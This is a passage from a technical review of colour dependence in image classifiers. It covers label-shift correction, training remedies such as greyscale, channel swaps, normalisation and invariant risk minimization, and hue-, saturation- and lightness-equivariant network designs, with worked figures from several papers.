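Confidence matters in practice because many systems accept confident predictions automatically and send only doubtful ones to a person, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Suppose a system accepted every answer with a confidence above 90%. The wrong answers on banded digits had an average confidence of 94%, so the system would accept at least 40% of them. If fewer were above 90%, the average would be below 94%.

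Shin and Kim's remedy, CANARY, adds a second check. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images in the predicted class, using only the directions in which the training images' features vary least. In 379 of 385 combinations of network and changed images, it ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone did. The gains were small. For the network EfficientNet-B4, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 83.2% to 84.1%.

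CANARY also fails when a changed image looks typical of the wrong class, as a minibus painted school-bus yellow could well do. Shin and Kim did not test recolouring separately. A simpler precaution is to draw a second confusion matrix from only the images that the classifier labels with confidence above the system's threshold, because nobody would review those errors.

### Predicting which classes will fail

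An ordinary confusion matrix, made before any colours change, may not show which classes are vulnerable. In the mouse cell test, the network labelled only one endosome in a thousand as Golgi on images from the training plates. Peroxisomes had the lowest recall on those images, at 97.6%, but improved to 98.5% under the new microscope.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) examined the question with 1,000 classes. Sharma and Dutta used three vision-language models that compare an image with the name of each class. Each model returned a list of plausible labels instead of just one, and the lists were long enough to include the right label for 90% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers then gave the models sketches of the same classes.

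The lists still included the right label for about 86% of the sketches overall, but the rate was below 70% in 10–12% of the classes and zero in the worst class. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70% if the true rate were 90%.

Sharma and Dutta then checked whether results on the original photographs could have identified these classes. For each class, they tried accuracy, average confidence, the probability given to the right label and how often the list included that label. The rank correlations with success on the sketches were only 0.06 to 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy on the sketches themselves had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.72, but measuring it requires labelled sketches.

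These results do not prove that prediction is impossible. Sketches differ from photographs in much more than colour, and leaving the right label off a list is a different error from making a wrong first choice. The researchers tested only single numbers for each class, and Sharma and Dutta say a more complex combination might do better. The off-diagonal cells might still contain useful hints, since the mouse-cell errors were mostly between classes that look alike. For recolouring, the colours of the training images are probably a better place to start. Oranges and school buses each have a characteristic colour, and recognising them depended on it.

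Measuring the failures directly requires labels from the new setting. Images in a recolouring test already have labels, but photographs from a new camera or clinic have none until someone adds them. A model's own predictions do not work as a substitute. When Sharma and Dutta used predictions as labels to adjust the lists for each class, the share of classes below 70% rose to between 36% and 57%. Real labels helped, but 15 per class, or 15,000 in all, raised the worst class only to about 53%.

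### Correcting for changed class frequencies

The confusion matrix from before a shift is still useful when only the class frequencies change, which is called label shift. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, gives the example of a disease test developed in normal times and then used in an epidemic, when many more patients are ill but the symptoms are the same. The old matrix makes it possible to estimate the new frequencies without new labels.

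If βᵢ is the new frequency of class i and Cᵢⱼ is a cell of the old row-normalised matrix, the share of images that receive label j should be

qⱼ = Σᵢ βᵢ Cᵢⱼ.

The tester counts the predicted labels to get q and solves for β. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of diseased eyes and 20% of healthy ones as diseased. At a new clinic, it labels 55% of all eyes as diseased. Then

0.55 = 0.9β + 0.2(1 − β),

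which gives β = 0.5, so half the eyes are diseased.

The calculation assumes that each class looks the same as before, and recolouring breaks this assumption. Suppose half the eyes at the clinic are diseased, but its images use a different colour map and the classifier now recognises only 50% of the diseased ones. It still labels 20% of the healthy eyes as diseased, so the share with that label is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. The old matrix turns this into

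β = (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.21.

The clinic would conclude that 21% of its patients' eyes are diseased when the true figure is 50%. It could detect the mistake from the result only if the failure were more extreme. For example, if the classifier labelled every eye as diseased, the formula would give an impossible frequency of 114%.

A simulation in *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) shows that knowing the true frequencies would not be enough. It used five classes of points scattered around five centres, and lists of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The lists met this target when only the frequencies changed, but when the variance of the points also rose by 20%, they fell short at every sample size, even with the correct frequencies.

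A related method, which estimates the frequencies from the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels, has the same weakness. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the method needs a classifier that is still reasonably accurate on the new images, a condition later work rarely mentions.

If the new colour map is known, the tester can recolour the old labelled images with it and measure the matrix again. In the example, the recall of diseased eyes in the new matrix is 50%, and the equation 0.35 = 0.5β + 0.2(1 − β) gives the correct answer, β = 0.5. The estimate is less precise, however, because an error of one percentage point in the share labelled diseased now shifts β by 3.3 points, compared with 1.4 before. If the classifier gives every recoloured image the same label, the two rows of the matrix are identical and the predicted labels contain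 no information about the class frequencies.

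## Reducing colour dependence through inputs and training

A remedy for colour dependence has to fit its cause. A network whose weights for some colours are untrained, because those colours were missing from the training data, needs a different remedy from one that has learned to use colour as a shortcut.

| Remedy | Unseen colours | Colour shortcut | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | Helps | Helps | Needs the original measurements |
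| Greyscale | Helps, except with brightness | Helps, except with brightness | Loses any useful colour |
| Varied colours in training | Helps | Helps if colours are independent of the label | Lower accuracy where colour is useful |
| Layer normalisation | Helps partly | Little reason to expect help | None on the digits |
| Greyscale channel with colour dropout | Uncertain | Uncertain | No published figures |
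| Invariant risk minimization | No help | Helps with suitable groups | Lower accuracy in the training colours |
| Group robust optimisation | No help | Helps with suitable groups | Needs a record of each image's group |
| Imitating an event-camera network | Helps slightly | Untested | 4.2 points on ordinary photographs |

### Raw values and greyscale

The most complete remedy for false-colour images is to train on the measurements themselves. The network then receives a thermal image as one grid of temperatures, so the choice of colour map cannot affect the result. The scale still has to be the same for every image, for example with 10 °C as 0 and 35 °C as 1. If the network was pretrained on photographs and expects three channels, the tester can copy the grid into all three.

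Photographs have no such underlying measurements, but converting them to grey removes hue and saturation. Both the training images and the new ones must be converted. The ordinary ResNet-34 scored 62.4% on grey photographs after being trained on colour ones, so its score does not show how well a network trained on grey photographs would do.

Converting an image to greyscale preserves differences in brightness. With the usual luminance weights, a full-strength red stroke becomes a grey of 76 and a green one a grey of 150. In Colored MNIST, a network could therefore still infer the original colour from the grey level and use it as a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues describe their greyscale comparison network as invariant to colour by construction, so it cannot have had this problem.

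A plain average of the three channels avoids the problem for the coloured digits. Each pixel has its original brightness in one channel and zero in the other two, so averaging produces the same image from the green, red, blue and banded versions of a digit. A network trained on averaged green digits would score the same on all three test sets.

The plain average does not remove every brightness difference between colours. Yellow fills two channels, so a yellow digit would be twice as bright as a green one. Subtracting each image's mean brightness and dividing by its standard deviation removes this difference if each image has a single tint, but if an image has several colours, the differences between them remain.

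Converting an image to greyscale can also erase an outline. The red (255, 0, 0) and the green (0, 130, 0) both have a luminance of 76, so a red berry against leaves of that green would disappear.

### Varied colours in training

A network trained on many colours learns weights for all of them. Elavarthi and colleagues trained a digit network on images that each used a single, randomly chosen colour channel. It scored at least 97% on all three test sets, including the banded digits, on which the green-only network fell to 21%. On green digits, it scored one percentage point lower than the green-only network.

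Random channel swaps provide this variety without new images. Each time an image comes up in training, the program puts its three channels in a random order. A green digit's pattern is then equally likely to end up in the red, green or blue channel, which gives the same mixture as the random-channel training set. Swaps cannot create every colour, however. They never turn pure green into yellow or put red and blue bands into an entirely green image.

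Colour jitter makes smaller changes. Shifting the hue of pure green by up to 30° either way gives tints from (128, 255, 0) to (0, 255, 128). These tints contain some red or blue, so every first-layer weight now receives a gradient. But every training digit still contains green, so the network may fail on pure red or blue.

Both methods can also break a colour shortcut, as long as the new colour is independent of the label. In the two training sets of Colored MNIST together, colour matches the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. If the program exchanges red and green with probability p, colour matches in

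0.85(1 − p) + 0.15p = 0.85 − 0.7p

of them. Once p exceeds 1/7, this is below 75%, and a classifier does better to follow shape when the two disagree. At p = 1/2, colour carries no information about the label. Mild hue jitter would do much less, because the red digits would stay reddish and the green ones greenish. The random hue changes in the solar detector's training failed for a similar reason, since they left pure red unchanged.

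Singh and colleagues tried both methods on photographs, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. For channel swaps, they trained the network with jitter and random swaps, then trained it further on the original colours alone. Each cell below gives accuracy after training with no colour changes, with jitter, and with jitter and swaps.

| Collection | Original colours | Greyscale | Switched channels |
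|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 88, 88, 87% | 81, 83, 84% | 73, 81, 85% |
| Pets | 89, 88, 87% | 72, 73, 78% | 62, 68, 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61, 60, 60% | 34, 37, 38% | 32, 35, 46% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48, 47, 44% | 24, 27, 26% | 22, 28, 32% |
| Flowers | 97, 98, 97% | 65, 79, 85% | 56, 76, 96% |
| Birds | 77, 75, 72% | 31, 39, 45% | 18, 34, 70% |

Most of the benefit remained after the second round of training, which used only normal colours. The loss in accuracy was about a point or less for most collections, but 3 points for Tiny ImageNet and 6 for birds. Plumage colour helps to identify a species, and random swaps train the network to rely on it less.

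The last column overstates how general the repair is. The random swaps in training had presumably produced the switched order used in the test. The bird network improved by 52 points on the switched photographs but by only 14 on grey ones, which the swaps could not produce.

For false-colour images where the values behind the colours are known, the equivalent method is to choose a colour map at random each time an image is used in training. If the task depends on real colour, as it does when judging whether fruit is ripe, training should include only harmless colour changes, such as a slight tint from the lighting.

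### Normalisation layers

The type of normalisation layer affects how a network responds to new colours. Batch normalisation applies the same stored averages to every test image. Layer normalisation calculates a mean and standard deviation for each image across all the feature maps in a layer. Instance normalisation does this separately for each feature map.

Elavarthi and colleagues trained the green-only network with each kind. The figures below for red and blue images are again calculated from their results on the mixed test sets.

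| Layer | Red and blue digits | Banded digits | Red and blue clothes | Banded clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 11% | 21% | 28% | 25% |
| Instance normalisation | 26% | 43% | 40% | 49% |
| Layer normalisation | 35% | 47% | 46% | 62% |

Accuracy on green images was no lower with the new layers, at 99% for digits and 92% for clothes. Elavarthi and colleagues recommend layer normalisation but give only one result for each combination, so its 4-point advantage over instance normalisation on banded digits could be due to the random starting weights, though this is much less likely for its 26-point advantage over batch normalisation.

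These layers can undo a change in the strength of a response. If recolouring multiplies all of a layer's features z by a positive number c, then

(cz − mean of cz) / (standard deviation of cz) = (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z),

so c disappears. Half-strength green digits would therefore look almost the same as full-strength ones to the later layers. A red digit is different, because its response comes entirely from untrained weights. Normalisation can bring that response to a familiar size, which may be why accuracy improved, but it cannot turn a random pattern into a trained one. Even with layer normalisation, the network misread about two thirds of the red and blue digits.

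Instance normalisation can do more if the program applies it to the image itself, before the first filter. This turns a uniformly tinted image grey, as does the rescaling of tinted training images described earlier. It can remove the tint from a coloured lamp, but it cannot undo hue rotation, which mixes the channels, or restore an empty channel. It would also remove the colour from a close-up of a ripe tomato.

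### A greyscale channel with colour dropout

Elavarthi and colleagues also added a fourth, grey channel to the network's input, calculated as a weighted average of the three colour channels. A dropout step then set all three colour channels to zero at random, leaving only the grey one, so the network had to learn to classify some images without colour.

They report that this version was more accurate than the original network on all the datasets, but they published no figures for it, so the size of the improvement is unknown. On green digits, there was almost no room for improvement. They also do not give the probability of dropping the colours.

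Dropout would probably remove only some of the network's dependence on colour, because it does not train the red and blue weights of a network that sees only green digits. A red digit would produce a useful response through the grey channel and a random one through the red channel, and the network would add the two. Switching off the colour channels during use would prevent this, but the network would then be an ordinary greyscale classifier.

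Colour dropout may also leave a colour shortcut in place, because the network can learn to use colour when it is present and shape when it is missing. Random new colours prevent this by making colour unreliable when it is present.

### Invariant risk minimization

Sometimes the tester cannot easily change the colours without damaging the images, but has training images from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, uses differences between these sources to identify reliable features. It requires one classifier to be the best possible for every source at once, given the features it uses.

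In practice the method adds a penalty to the loss. If Rₑ is the average loss in group e and Φ is the classifier's score, training minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(wΦ)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

The number w multiplies every score. If the derivative is not zero, scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that group, so the classifier is too cautious or too confident there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

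In Colored MNIST, the penalty exposes colour as a shortcut. Colour is right 85% of the time across the two training sets combined, so a colour-only classifier fitted to both gives scores of ±ln(0.85/0.15) = ±1.73. The best scores would be ±1.39 in the set where colour is right 80% of the time and ±2.20 in the set where it is right 90% of the time. The best multiplier for the classifier's scores is therefore 0.80 in the first set and 1.27 in the second, so its penalty is above zero. Shape is right 75% of the time in both sets, so a shape-only classifier's best scores are ±1.10 in both and its penalty is zero.

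With the usual logistic loss, the penalty on colour is small, since the derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087 and their squares add up to 0.015. The colour rule's total loss over the two sets is 0.845 and the shape rule's is 1.125, so λ must exceed about 19 before the shape rule has the lower sum.

The table shows the averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
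| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method removed most of the dependence on colour, but simple greyscale images did better on both the training and the test sets. The remaining dependence can be estimated from the two accuracies. If a is the error rate when colour agrees with the label and d the rate when it disagrees, then

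0.85a + 0.15d = 0.292 and 0.10a + 0.90d = 0.331,

which gives a ≈ 28% and d ≈ 34%. A classifier that ignored colour would have the same error rate in both cases. For the ordinary network, the same calculation gives about 0% and 92%.

Invariant risk minimization needs groups of images with different links between colour and label. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both groups, the penalty on the colour rule would have been zero. Shuffling all the images together has the same effect, so the tester must record where each image came from. Two groups were enough here, but Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that the method generalises covers only linear models and may require many more groups. The method cannot help with unseen colours, because weights for an empty channel affect neither the loss nor the penalty.

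### Group robust optimisation and the worst case

Group robust optimisation also uses groups, but it minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the groups. Reweighting is not enough on Colored MNIST, because under any weighting of the two training sets, colour predicts the label correctly for between 80% and 90% of images, which is more often than shape does.

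Minimising the worst group's error would favour shape if the training images were instead grouped by whether their colour agrees with the label. A colour-only rule would be wrong for every image in the group where they disagree, while a perfect shape rule would be wrong for 25% of the images in each group. This grouping requires the tester to know the colour of every training image.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, cite earlier work in which training on the worst group alone was unstable. They instead add a penalty to the ordinary loss. For each class, they take the largest difference in average loss between two colours (or other irrelevant attributes), then average this over the classes. On Colored MNIST, the penalty would be 1.73 for the colour-only rule and zero for the shape rule. Their experiments used texts and photographs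 of faces and birds, so the penalty's effect on coloured digits is unknown.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, asked how badly such classifiers could do on Colored MNIST if the link between colour and label changed in any way. They assume that the digits, the labelling and the way colour is applied to an image stay the same. A program then searches for the worst case, meaning the link between label and colour that gives a particular classifier the highest error. This worst case does not cover new colours or changes to the digits.

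| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.95 |
| Group robust optimisation | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Their own method | about 0.25 |
| Greyscale images | 0.25 |

Given the noisy labels, the best possible worst-case error is 0.25. The method reaches this by training on the bad cases that its search finds. The first generated dataset linked green almost perfectly with label 1, and the next linked red with label 1, so a network trained on both could no longer gain anything from colour. The training step is group robust optimisation, so that technique's poor result in the table comes from the groups it was given, both of which linked red with label 1.

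Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the new method, because it is given the information that only the choice of colour can change. The greyscale network uses the same information and does equally well with much less work.

The 0.65 for invariant risk minimization is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Jalaldoust and colleagues attribute the gap to their search for the worst link between colour and label, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues used one fixed test set, but this difference can't account for the whole gap. Colour already disagreed with the label in 90% of the fixed test set, and the error was 33.1%. The error rate on those images was therefore at most 0.331 / 0.9, or 37%, so a complete reversal of colour could not have raised it to 65%. The two networks probably differed in their training, or the artificially generated test images were harder. In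 either case, a tester should not assume that the method will work as well as it did in the original experiment.

### Imitating a network trained without colour

Another approach is to train a classifier partly to imitate a network that never received colour, which is a form of knowledge distillation. *The Shape of Events* does this with a network trained on event-camera recordings. These came from an existing collection made by showing the ImageNet photographs on a monitor and recording them with an event camera, so each photograph has a matching recording. The ResNet-34 being trained receives the photograph, and its loss is

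0.8 × (loss on the correct label) + 0.2 × 9 × (difference from the event network's probabilities).

The factor of 9 offsets a step that evens out both networks' probabilities before the comparison. After training, the classifier needs only ordinary photographs.

Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on grey photographs but fell by 4.2 on the originals. The event network was a weak teacher, with an accuracy of only 48.4% on its own recordings. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the colours will be missing. If a share q of the images is grey, the new network gets more images right only if

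2.2q > 4.2(1 − q),

which means that q must exceed about 66%. For photographs with rotated hues, where the gain was 4.4 points, the break-even share is about 49%. If only 10% of the images are grey, the trade pays off only if a mistake on one of them costs at least 17 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary photograph.

Other networks to imitate gave better results:

| Network imitated | Original colours | Greyscale | Rotated hues |
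|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
| Event-camera network | 69.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Network trained on outlines | 71.1% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| Network trained on grey photographs | 74.6% | 69.5% | – |

The outlines came from a standard edge-finding program, and imitating a network trained on them beat the event version in all three columns. Imitating the greyscale network gave the best results on both original and grey photographs, so this comparison showed no trade-off between the two. *The Shape of Events* shows the greyscale version's results on rotated hues only in a graph, and describes its resistance to hue rotation as similar to the event version's or weaker. But the greyscale version was almost five points more accurate on the original photographs, so it may still have labelled more of the rotated ones correctly.

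Reducing colour dependence is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to choose event-camera data. The trade-off was even worse with the longer training routine, where the event version lost 5.1 points on the original images and gained 1.8 on those with rotated hues. But it labelled 28.1% of a collection of sketches correctly, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary network, and its features did slightly better across 19 other image collections, by an average of 1.6 points. Each distillation run took about a day and a half on eight graphics processors, compared with just over half a day for ordinary training.

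### Which remedy to try first

The simplest remedies did at least as well as the elaborate ones wherever researchers compared them, so a sensible order is:

1. **Use raw values** if the colours come only from a colour map and the measurements still exist.
2. **Convert to greyscale** if colour is irrelevant to the task, and even out the brightness if it varies with the original colour.
3. **Vary the colours in training** if some colour is useful or the network has to accept colour images. To break a shortcut, draw the new colours independently of the label.
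4. **Change the normalisation** if the new images differ mainly in an even tint or in the strength of their colours.
5. **Use group methods** if a shortcut remains and the training images come from sources with different links between colour and label.
6. **Imitate another network** if there is time for a second round of training, starting with one trained on grey photographs.

After each attempt to reduce colour dependence, the tester should repeat the recolouring test with colours not used in that attempt. For a network trained with channel swaps, hue rotation by 60° is a good choice because it turns pure red into yellow, which no channel swap can do. A network trained on several colour maps should be tested with a new one, and a greyscale network should be tested with lighter and darker images. If the tester uses these results to choose between remedies, the final test needs another set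 of colours.

The repaired network also needs retesting on images in their original colours, class by class. A drop of six points, as with the birds, could be spread evenly over 200 species or concentrated in a few that differ mainly in colour. The difference matrix between the old and repaired networks, calculated on unchanged images, shows which species lost recall and which species they are now mistaken for.

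## Networks built to be invariant or equivariant to colour

Training a network on varied colours encourages it to give the same answer when colours change, but does not guarantee that it will. A network's structure can guarantee the same answer for certain colour changes, whatever its weights are.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an image, g a recolouring such as turning every hue by 90°, and f a network or one of its layers. Then f is invariant to g if

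f(gx) = f(x),

so the recolouring has no effect on the output. It is equivariant to g if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is a known rearrangement of the features. Recolouring the image before it enters the network then has the same effect as rearranging the features afterwards. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the features as they are.

Ordinary convolutional layers are already equivariant to changes of position. *On Color and Symmetries for Data Efficient Deep Learning* (Lengyel, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat. Moving the cat moves its pattern in the feature map by the same amount, while the map's largest value stays the same.

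To do the same for hue in four steps, a network can make four copies of the image, with hues turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and apply the same filters to each. A red digit and the same digit turned by 90° then produce the same four feature maps in different places:

| Input | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red digit | from red | from yellow-green | from cyan | from violet |
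| Yellow-green digit | from yellow-green | from cyan | from violet | from red |

Suppose a filter's four responses at one spot are 2, 7, 1 and 4 for the red digit, and 7, 1, 4 and 2 for the yellow-green digit. The change from red to yellow-green moves the first response to the end and shifts the others one place to the left. This move is g′. Taking the largest of the four responses, a step called pooling, gives 7 both times, so the pooled feature is invariant.

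Later layers must preserve this order. Each of their filters has a separate set of weights for each of the four maps, here called a, b, c and d, and the network applies the filter four times, moving on one place each time:

output 1 = aF₁ + bF₂ + cF₃ + dF₄
output 2 = aF₂ + bF₃ + cF₄ + dF₁

and so on. If the maps F₁ to F₄ all move one place, output 1 becomes what output 2 was before. This is true for any values of a, b, c and d, so training cannot break it. Layers of this kind are called group convolutions.

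### Colour-invariant input layers

An older approach is to remove the effect of lighting before the first ordinary layer. Lengyel starts from a physical model of reflected light, the Kubelka-Munk model:

E = e × [(1 − ρ)² × R + ρ].

E is the light that reaches the camera at one wavelength, e is the light falling on the object, R is the share that the material reflects, and ρ describes the light that bounces straight off a shiny surface. For a matte surface ρ is zero, which leaves E = e × R. If the light is also white and even, e is the same everywhere, and it disappears when the change in E from one point to the next is divided by E itself:

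(∂E/∂x) / E = (∂R/∂x) / R.

For example, two neighbouring points that reflect 20% and 30% of the light give readings of 20 and 30 under a lamp of strength 100. The change divided by the first reading is 10/20, or 0.5. Under a lamp of strength 40, the readings are 8 and 12, and the result is still 0.5.

The input layer called W calculates such ratios for brightness and for two measures of how the light varies with wavelength, both horizontally and vertically. It combines the six ratios into a single grid of edge strengths, which replaces the colour image. Lengyel and three co-authors first published it in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021). They trained a ResNet-18 on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and compared W with layers that ignore more:

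| Input | Designed to ignore | Accuracy by day | Accuracy by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | Nothing | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| W | Light intensity | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| C | Light intensity, shading | 78.0% | 53.4% |
| N | Light intensity, shading, colour of the light | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| H | Light intensity, shading, shiny reflections | 75.2% | 50.5% |

Of the four, W ignores the fewest kinds of variation, and it did best. The other three miss edges between weakly coloured areas and amplify noise in dark parts of the picture. Even at night, therefore, the loss of information from ignoring more kinds of variation outweighed the benefit.

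The guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate, and the model assumes matte, opaque surfaces and one even light source. The guarantee does not apply to false-colour images, because their colours do not come from reflected light.

### Rotating red, green and blue

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, built a network that is equivariant to hue and can keep the colour information. They treat each pixel's red, green and blue values as a point in a cube and rotate it around the diagonal from black to white. This changes the hue and leaves greys alone. A rotation of 90° gives

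new red = 0.333 × red − 0.244 × green + 0.911 × blue
new green = 0.911 × red + 0.333 × green − 0.244 × blue
new blue = −0.244 × red + 0.911 × green + 0.333 × blue.

The network rotates its first-layer filters instead of the image, because rotating either one produces the same set of responses.

A rotated colour can fall outside the cube. Pure red (255, 0, 0) becomes (85, 232, −62), and an 8-bit image cannot store −62. If the software clips it to 0 and then rotates the colour back, the result is (240, 57, 21). The filters are not clipped, so they no longer match the recoloured image exactly. Rotations of 120° and 240° avoid the problem because they only exchange the channels.

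The usual rescaling of the input, which uses a separate mean and standard deviation for each colour channel, can break a network's equivariance to hue. It distorts the RGB cube, so a hue change is no longer a simple rotation. Lengyel and colleagues therefore use one mean and one standard deviation for all three channels.

They tested three-step networks on photographs with hues shifted by up to 180° in either direction. Each cell below gives accuracy in the original colours, then average accuracy over all hue shifts.

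| Collection | Ordinary | Equivariant | Ordinary with colour jitter | Equivariant with colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 66.8 → 13.4% | 68.2 → 33.3% | 68.8 → 68.4% | 74.2 → 73.9% |
| Pets | 69.9 → 37.6% | 70.2 → 54.0% | 72.7 → 72.3% | 73.3 → 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 → 85.3% | 93.7 → 90.9% | 93.0 → 92.9% | 93.5 → 93.4% |
| ImageNet | 69.7 → 54.7% | 66.9 → 56.9% | 69.4 → 67.1% | 65.6 → 64.5% |

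Colour jitter takes much less computation than the equivariant design and, when each was used alone, did better on shifted hues. The equivariant flower network recovered its accuracy at hue shifts of 120° and −120° but lost most of it in between, which explains its low average. Jitter improves accuracy at those intermediate shifts, and combining the two methods beat jitter alone by more than five points on flowers. On ImageNet, the combination did worse than jitter alone except when the researchers limited the equivariant layers to the first two of the network's four stages. That version scored 69.4% on the original photographs and 68.7% on the hue-shifted ones.

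The same comparison included the W layer, without jitter. It is not guaranteed to withstand hue changes, but its accuracy on flowers fell only from 68.7% to 59.0%. On CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, it scored 75.3% in the original colours, below the ordinary network's 93.7%.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) avoid the cube by recolouring the image itself in HSL. HSL has the same hue as HSV but calculates saturation differently. Its third coordinate is lightness, which they call luminance, and it is the average of a pixel's largest and smallest channels.

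Hue is an angle, so the network can shift it by 90° and wrap around at 360°. Pure red becomes RGB (128, 255, 0), and reversing the shift restores the red, up to rounding. In a direct comparison of four-step networks, shifting hue this way reduced the equivariance error by a factor of more than 1,000.

Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1 and do not wrap around. Raising a saturation of 0.8 by 0.5 would give 1.3, which the network clips to 1. Lowering the clipped value by 0.5 then gives 0.5 instead of the original 0.8. Shifting the feature maps also loses information, because zeros replace any maps that move past the end.

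### Turning an interval into a circle

*A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* removes the clipping by placing saturation and lightness on circles as well. Three circles, one for each coordinate, form the "hypertorus" of the title. For saturation, the formula is

saturation = 0.5 + 0.5 × sin θ.

A saturation of 0.75 requires sin θ = 0.5, so θ is 30°. Steps of 90° from there lead to 120°, 210° and 300°. The saturations at the four angles are 0.75, 0.93, 0.25 and 0.07, all of which are valid, and the next step returns to 0.75. A step along the circle therefore reorders the four feature maps, just as a hue rotation does.

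To compare the two designs, the paper measures the equivariance error

|f(gx) − g′f(x)| / |f(gx) + g′f(x)|,

which is zero when the guarantee holds exactly. Averaged over networks with 3 to 15 saturation steps, it was 0.445 for the clipped design and 4.66 × 10⁻⁶ for the circular one. The tiny remainder is probably rounding error.

This near-perfect figure does not extend to every change of saturation. Each value except the two extremes occurs at two places on the circle, and an image file does not record which one a pixel occupies. A pixel moved from 30° to 120° has a saturation of 0.93, but so does a pixel at 60°. If the network starts from 60°, its four copies have saturations of 0.93, 0.75, 0.07 and 0.25. These are the same values as from 120° but in the opposite order, and no move around the circle turns one order into the other.

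The sine also stretches the scale unevenly. Raising saturation from 0.5 to 0.75 takes a turn of 30°, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 takes 60°, so adding 0.25 to every pixel's saturation turns different pixels by different angles. The experiments may have used a simpler, linear formula, because the paper lists 0.25 and 0.75 as values whose four copies contain repeats. That is true if saturation changes linearly with angle, but not if it follows a sine.

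*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from some of the same researchers, states the straight-line version explicitly and uses it for lightness in networks that control robots. A lightness of 0.3 becomes 54°, and its four copies have lightnesses of 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. If the whole image gets lighter by 0.5, the copies become 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, which is the right order. But a pixel that started at 0.6 would need a lightness of 1.1, and the guarantee fails because the camera or software clips it to 1.

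The guarantee for brightening with four steps therefore covers only a shift of exactly 0.5, in an image with no pixel lighter than 0.5. Sixteen steps would allow shifts of 0.125. For other changes in lighting, the researchers prove only a limit on how much the network's features can change. Their robots still had the highest success rate of the methods compared in every changed lighting condition, including real lamps at new strengths and angles.

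### Results on shapes, tissue and photographs

The clearest test of hue uses 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn images of objects in a room. The training images use only the five warm hues, out of ten, for the object, floor and walls. One shifted test set uses cold hues for all three, and the other uses them only for the object. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Network | Familiar hues | Everything shifted | Only the object shifted |
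|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44 | 0% | 51.25% | 26.66% |
| RGB rotation, three steps | 0% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| RGB rotation, four steps | 0% | 0.60% | 0.53% |
| HSL, three steps | 0% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| HSL, four steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row applies to both the 2024 network and the hypertoroidal one, which treat hue the same way. If the ten hues are evenly spaced, each cold hue is exactly 180° from a warm one, or two of the network's four steps. The guarantee then makes the result in the middle column certain, because the network gives each shifted image the same answer as its familiar counterpart. It does not cover the last column, where the object's hue changes but the room's does not, so success there depended on what the network had learned.

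The figures for the ordinary network are less reliable. The 2024 paper reports the same 51.25% and 26.66% for a much smaller network, with about 20,000 parameters instead of 2.6 million, so one of the papers has probably mislabelled the network. The 26.66% figure also had a standard deviation of 19.6 percentage points over three runs. The contrast with the equivariant networks is large enough to hold despite both problems.

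On a version of 3D Shapes with changed saturations, the clipped design misclassified at most 0.04% of images and the circular one none, while the ordinary network misclassified about 42%. The large difference in equivariance error between the clipped and circular designs therefore made almost no difference to accuracy. It may have mattered more when hue, saturation and lightness all changed at random. In that test, the older network, built for hue and saturation only, misclassified 9.8% of images, and the circular one with four steps for each coordinate misclassified none.

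Medical images are a harder test because nobody controls the colour shift. Camelyon17 contains images of stained lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the networks had to classify images from a hospital that was not in their training set. The results are averages over five runs.

| Network | Wrong answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.9% | 7.6 |
| RGB rotation | 28.8% | 9.9 |
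| Clipped, saturation | 16.1% | 2.7 |
| Circular, hue | 27.5% | 3.4 |
| Circular, saturation | 12.1% | 2.2 |
| Circular, lightness | 21.9% | 2.3 |
| Circular, all three | 20.0% | 1.3 |

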